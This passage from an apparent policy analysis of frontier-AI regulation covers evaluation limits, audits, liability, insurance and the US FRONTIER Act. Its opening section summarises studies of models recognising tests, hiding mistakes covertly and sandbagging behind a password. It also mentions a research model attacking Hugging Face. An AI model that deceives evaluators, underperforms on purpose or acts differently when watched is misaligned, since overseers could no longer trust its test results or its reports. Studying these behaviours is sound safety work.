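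Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations have only about a 10% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). If the model then has a million conversations a day after release, it would happen about 100 times a day.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would have picked out the test 83% of the time, and people 92%. Developers have since released much stronger models.

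A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make the results less reliable. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding a mistake from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers showed that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. They couldn't tell how much of the improvement would last outside the laboratory.

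Models can also score below their real ability on tests. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects unless the user supplied a password. The models would have looked safe to a regulator without the password. The experiment shows that a developer could cheat on a compulsory test this way, but not that any developer has.

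These limits make it very hard to prove that a model is safe, but testers can still prove that one is dangerous. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how its experts found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. Constantin reports that, more recently, two OpenAI models completed AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. OpenAI's own alignment tests were also good enough to stop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

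Failing a safety test is a good reason to hold a model back, but passing is only weak evidence that it is safe to release. A licence would require officials to treat a pass as sufficient, and the public might believe them. Governments could avoid this problem by requiring companies to submit models to the best available tests and disclose the results, without licensing them. If the science is too weak for regulators to rely on, it is also too weak for the companies, which already base release decisions partly on their own tests. Giving testers more time with each model would probably also improve the science.

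### Would the law go out of date?

Governor Gavin Newsom gave a version of this argument in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with much stricter duties than the law he signed a year later. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Europe had a similar problem with the AI Act, which had no rules for general-purpose models when the Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on these models while negotiating the rest.

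Lawmakers can avoid much of this by putting the aim in the statute and the method somewhere easier to change. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", while inspectors and codes of practice supply the detail. The Act applies to warehouse robots, which its drafters did not foresee. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants binding duties on developers, agrees that regulation must become more flexible.

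A broad duty is flexible, but a company can't be sure what it requires until a regulator or a court decides. AI developers would start with no case law, whereas employers have had fifty years of cases to learn what "reasonably practicable" means. Voluntary rules can be just as vague, though, and the White House's August framework is an example.

### Do companies tell a regulator less?

AISI's record is the best argument for cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models, without any power to compel developers. A company that fears a fine might send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers and discourage staff from writing down their doubts.

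However, companies don't volunteer everything. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes public disclosure about how companies develop AI as minimal. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of the redacted material may have been sensitive, but readers can't check. Unlike AISI, the EU's AI Office can formally demand information that a company leaves out.

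Companies in other industries have remained fairly frank with regulators even when disclosure is compulsory. In 2006, Congress removed one reason for American banks to hide confidential legal advice from their supervisors by letting them share it without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else in court. Drug companies must report suspected side effects to regulators, and they still ask the same regulators for advice on how to design trials. Companies in these industries cooperate partly because they need the regulator's goodwill, and AISI can't count on that need to the same extent.

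### Can one country act alone?

Reynolds said no country could pass such a law on its own, and that much of the AI race was competition between the United States and China. Narayan had told the committee in July that Britain could not stop very capable models from coming out of China, where developers increasingly publish the weights. He concluded that Britain should prepare its essential services for attacks and not rely on containing the models.

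He is right about open weights. A British testing duty would not bind a Chinese developer that sells nothing in Britain, and people could download its model anyway. But this is no reason to leave closed models untested, since their developers do sell in Britain. According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries already do this for cars and medicines, whoever makes them. The EU, California and South Korea have each passed AI laws without waiting for a global agreement.

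It would still be better for governments to work together. A developer facing twenty different national tests would have reason to complain, and governments could solve this by accepting one another's results. That is a good reason for Burnham to seek a common standard through the G20. But an international agreement doesn't normally bind private companies in Britain until Parliament passes a law implementing it. If the Manchester Compact is to require independent checks, ministers will need the kind of legislation that Reynolds rejected.

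### Which laws do the arguments count against?

| Argument | Testing duty | Licence | Fixed technical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | Some force, less if the duty is cheap and quick | Strong | Some force |
| Cost and large firms | Weak if only the largest developers are covered | Strong, mainly because of delay | Some force |
| Immature science | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Ageing law | Weak | Strong only if the law fixes the criteria | Strong |
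| Less frankness | Some force, less with legal protection for what companies disclose | Strong | Some force |
| One country alone | Strong for open weights, weak for closed models | The same | The same |

Reynolds rejected even a testing duty, so his position depends on the arguments about access, frankness and acting alone. The first two are predictions about how companies would react, and there is little evidence on either so far. Australia may provide some, because it plans to make independent evaluation compulsory in 2027. It has fewer people than Britain and builds no leading frontier models, so if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep selling their newest models there, Britain will have much less reason to think they would leave over a similar law.

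## What could stand between voluntary promises and licensing?

Several measures weaker than a licence would still bind developers. A government could give its testers a legal right to examine models, require outside audits, make developers pay for harm, force them to buy insurance, or set conditions when it buys AI for its own use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, made the fullest British case for new powers on 18 November 2026.

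### Ten gaps in Britain's rules

The committee called AISI's work invaluable but pointed out that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps:

1. no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable;
2. no statutory power to obtain models;
3. no independent verification of safety claims;
4. too few controls on internal use, training and containment;
5. no requirement for safety evidence before release;
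6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt a model;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

Without a power to obtain models, AISI can test only what a developer agrees to hand over. Independent verification would also cover a developer's claims about its own practices, such as that it monitors its agents closely or stores its weights securely. An outsider would have to check those claims inside the company.

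Requiring evidence of safety before release would shift work from the regulator to the developer. A drug company has to show trial results before it sells a medicine, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the medicine is harmful. An AI developer would similarly have to explain in advance why it thinks a model is safe enough. This would be a licence if an official had to accept the explanation before release, but a much lighter duty if the developer only had to file it.

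The power to stop a model matters when AISI and a developer disagree about a danger. At present the developer decides. The committee wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable.

The committee thinks no single approach is enough. It suggests combining targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also recommends a regulator separate from AISI. AISI would then test models without having to fine their developers, which would help to protect the voluntary cooperation its work has depended on. But AISI could hardly keep a serious danger from the regulator, so Parliament would have to specify which findings it passes on.

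Ministers normally reply to a committee within two months, which in this case means by 18 January 2027.

### A right to test without a power to approve

The lightest of these measures would require a developer to give government testers a model some weeks before release, with filters off and documentation attached. The testers would report what they found, and the developer would still decide whether to launch. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a similar American proposal, in which CAISI would be the tester.

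The main weakness of a right of access is that a developer can lawfully ignore a bad result. A published result would be harder to ignore. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can't order an airline to make changes, but it publishes its findings, and the organisations it addresses have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. A right of access would therefore be much more useful if testers could also publish a summary without needing permission from a minister or the developer.

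The right would also have to begin before a model is used internally, because a right that began at public release would not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

### Audits at different depths

An auditor can check many things that a model test can't, such as who can copy the weights or whether staff investigate alarms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first is an examination of particular systems over a limited period. The fourth, which is not yet feasible, is continuous checking that could detect a company's attempt to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

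A hospital that reads an audit report would then know how thorough the audit was. But auditors compete for customers. If a careful audit takes 20 people six months and a superficial one takes five people a month, a developer that only needs a signature will buy the superficial one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from being undercut. Its author has a business interest in such rules, but the problem is real, and the auditors promised under the Joint Commitment could face it too. A regulator could go further and assign an auditor to each developer instead of letting the developer choose.

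### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft certification shows what can go wrong when a company does much of its own checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. Boeing therefore paid many of the engineers who decided for the FAA whether Boeing's designs met the rules.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made it about four times as powerful at low speeds, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings set it off on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements.

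A US House committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey for its investigative report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In the survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported potential undue pressure. The FAA also made its own mistakes. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair, but it let the aircraft keep flying.

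The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work.

Governments that want to audit AI developers will also need outside help. The Boeing case suggests they should guard against checkers who depend on the developer for their pay, changes to a model after the checkers review it, and a regulator with too few experts to overrule the checkers or the developer.

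### An industry body with a public supervisor

American stockbrokers pay for their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It writes rules, inspects firms and fines them. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can discipline it. AI developers could set up a similar body, perhaps by combining the Joint Commitment's separate auditors into one shared inspectorate.

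Such a body could pay higher salaries than a government and compare developers with one another. Its main weakness would be its small membership. The stockbrokers' authority oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without much harm to its budget. A body with five or six members would depend heavily on each one, and each would have a say in the rules for its rivals. The public supervisor would therefore need its own access to the models and the power to act when the body doesn't.

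### Making developers pay for harm

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its models best. Both negligence and strict liability also cover developers that refuse to join a voluntary scheme.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million a year. It would refuse a safeguard costing $300 million a year, even if that safeguard removed the whole risk.

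Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages when a model does limited damage but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the catastrophe that did not happen, so the developer would pay for the risk while it still had the money. Judges would have to estimate how close each incident came to disaster, and experts would disagree widely about that.

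Some proposals would give legal protection to developers that pass an audit. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given a developer a defence in some injury lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model. This gives developers a good reason to volunteer for audits, but it also makes lenient auditors more valuable to them, because a cheap certificate could protect them from a costly lawsuit. A safer version would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise.

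Liability could also help with fairness if lawmakers shifted the burden of proof. For example, an employer that had never compared its hiring software's results across groups might have to prove that the software was fair.

### When insurers reduce risk

Lawmakers could require developers to insure against the harm their models cause. Careless developers would then pay higher premiums even before anything went wrong. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers employed engineers to inspect their customers' boilers, because preventing an explosion saved the insurer a payout. This worked because boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn the causes, inspectors could see many of the faults, and insurers could refuse to cover owners who didn't repair them.

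Insurance against hacking has been less impressive. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore describe market pressures that limit how much insurers improve their customers' security. An insurer that asks difficult questions may lose the customer to one that doesn't. Compulsory insurance would bring in more customers, but it wouldn't solve that problem unless the law also required a minimum level of inspection.

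Insurers also have few past AI disasters to base prices on, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

Shared insurance, as used in American nuclear power, is a partial answer. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident at any operator's plant, all of them must contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at that amount. A similar pool would give each AI developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety, but the public would still bear any damage above the cap.

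### The government as a customer

A public body can refuse to buy a model unless the developer provides independent test results, meets a named security standard and reports incidents quickly. Such conditions can take effect fast because they may not need a new statute. The president needed none for the federal rule against "ideological bias" in the language models that agencies buy.

Procurement could do more for fairness than most of the other measures. Governments use AI on people who claim benefits, pay tax or deal with the police, so they could require suppliers to test their systems on realistic cases and report the results for each group. They could also require the records that a rejected claimant would need to challenge the decision in court.

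Procurement conditions bind only companies that want the contract, and a supplier could sell the government a well-tested version and sell everyone else a different one. A ministry that badly wants a particular model may waive its terms. Conditions work best when many public buyers use the same ones, since a developer might ignore one hospital but not a whole health service.

| Design | Coverage | Reach | Timing | Force | Help with fairness and security |
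|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Dangerous capabilities | Developer | Before release, or earlier if the law says so | Fine for refusing a test; none for ignoring the result | Little for fairness; some for security |
| Mandatory audits | Company practices and safeguards | Developer | Before and after release | Depends on who must act on the findings | Good for security; fairness only if the audit includes it |
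| Supervised industry body | Whatever its rules include | Member companies | Before and after release | Fines or expulsion, backed by the supervisor | Good for security; probably weak for fairness |
| Liability | Provable harm | Developer, deployer or both | After harm, though the threat works earlier | Court orders and damages | Good for fairness if victims can get evidence; some for security |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurable harm | Developer | Before harm, through premiums and inspections | Loss of cover | Some for security; little for fairness unless the policy covers discrimination |
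| Procurement conditions | Whatever the contract includes | Suppliers to government | Before purchase | Loss of the contract | Good for both, in public services |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has a more direct proposal for fairness. Rijo reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions, and due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers. Developers would have to look for foreseeable harm and act on what they find, so they could no longer leave it entirely to their customers to prevent discrimination.

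### The FRONTIER Act

Members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most detailed proposal for outside checking, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license the checkers but not the models. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it.

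The bill would place more duties on larger companies. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such incidents include any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which California's definition may not cover. A developer that over three years has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.

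The strictest duties would apply to companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Roughly five companies meet those thresholds, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records and systems, including those for internal use, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

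An author from Fathom, the organisation that developed the idea of such verifiers, compares their work to an "independent crash test" in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The comparison is too generous to the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers would mainly review policies, monitoring and safeguards. A company could release a new model between reports without waiting for the verifiers.

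The bill deals with some of the faults in Boeing's case. Verifiers would have to be independent of the AI industry, and they would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not tone it down first. If a model's new abilities made an earlier finding invalid, the verifier would have seven days to report that.

The government's side is weaker. A new under secretary would write the rules, license the verifiers and read the reports, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post in a single line among its definitions. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it as training becomes more efficient. The work would also start slowly, because the rules would not be due until 180 days after the bill became law, and the largest developers would then have up to a year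 after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

The standard for adequate safeguards is also loose. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $50 billion. It would pass with $60 billion in expected benefits, even if most of those benefits went to the developer and its customers and the damage fell on everyone else.

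Verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. To win, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This would make it easier to attract firms to risky work, but it would remove much of the fear of being sued that keeps auditors careful. The threat of losing their licence would have to keep verifiers careful instead.

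### Who could block a release?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds to define a catastrophe as California's SB 53. A first order could be based on a preliminary finding and last 45 days. A final order would require written reasons and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could get a hearing within the department and later go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to prison.

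Policy Gradients, a policy blog, presents this as a strength because industry specialists would do the checking and the department would step in only if a catastrophe were imminent. But safeguards can be inadequate without a catastrophe being imminent. If a verifier recommended a repair, the developer would have to reply within 14 days, and the government would see the verifier's opinion of the reply. The bill sets no specific fine for failing to make the repair.

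These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers the written reasons and the route of appeal that Anthropic lacked in June. However, the Commerce Department cited national security that month, and a future administration could claim that national security is a different reason from catastrophic risk.

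On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Going to court first would protect a developer from a hasty or political order, but it would also delay the government's response in an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, lasted only about two and a half days. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

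Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a tougher approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The Energy Department would test the most advanced models, and developers could not release one without taking part, even if the government had not proved it dangerous. A year later, the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

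| Proposal | Who tests or checks? | Who can block a release? | On what proof? | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with licensed verifiers for the largest | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary finding is enough at first | Overrides state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause |
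| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Energy Department | The law itself, until the developer takes part | Failure to take part | No override |

The House Science Committee's substitute text for another bill, H.R. 9363 (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute. That would make it harder for an administration to close or rename the government's testing office.

### State law and the bills' prospects

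The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act first published a broader draft in June. It would have restricted state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It also included whistleblower protections that the July bill lacks, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The July bill would override fewer state laws but sets no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as those the bill is meant to override. States could still enforce civil rights law, regulate deployers, protect children and set terms for the AI they buy, so Colorado's rules on automated decisions would probably survive. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers under the new law.

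The changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in another statement on the site. A state that gave up its own law would still take a risk, because most of the federal duties would begin a year or more after the bill passed.

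The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by 9 September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before 3 January 2027, it will lapse that day, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October, which include a federal role in testing. She is well placed to lead the committee from January.
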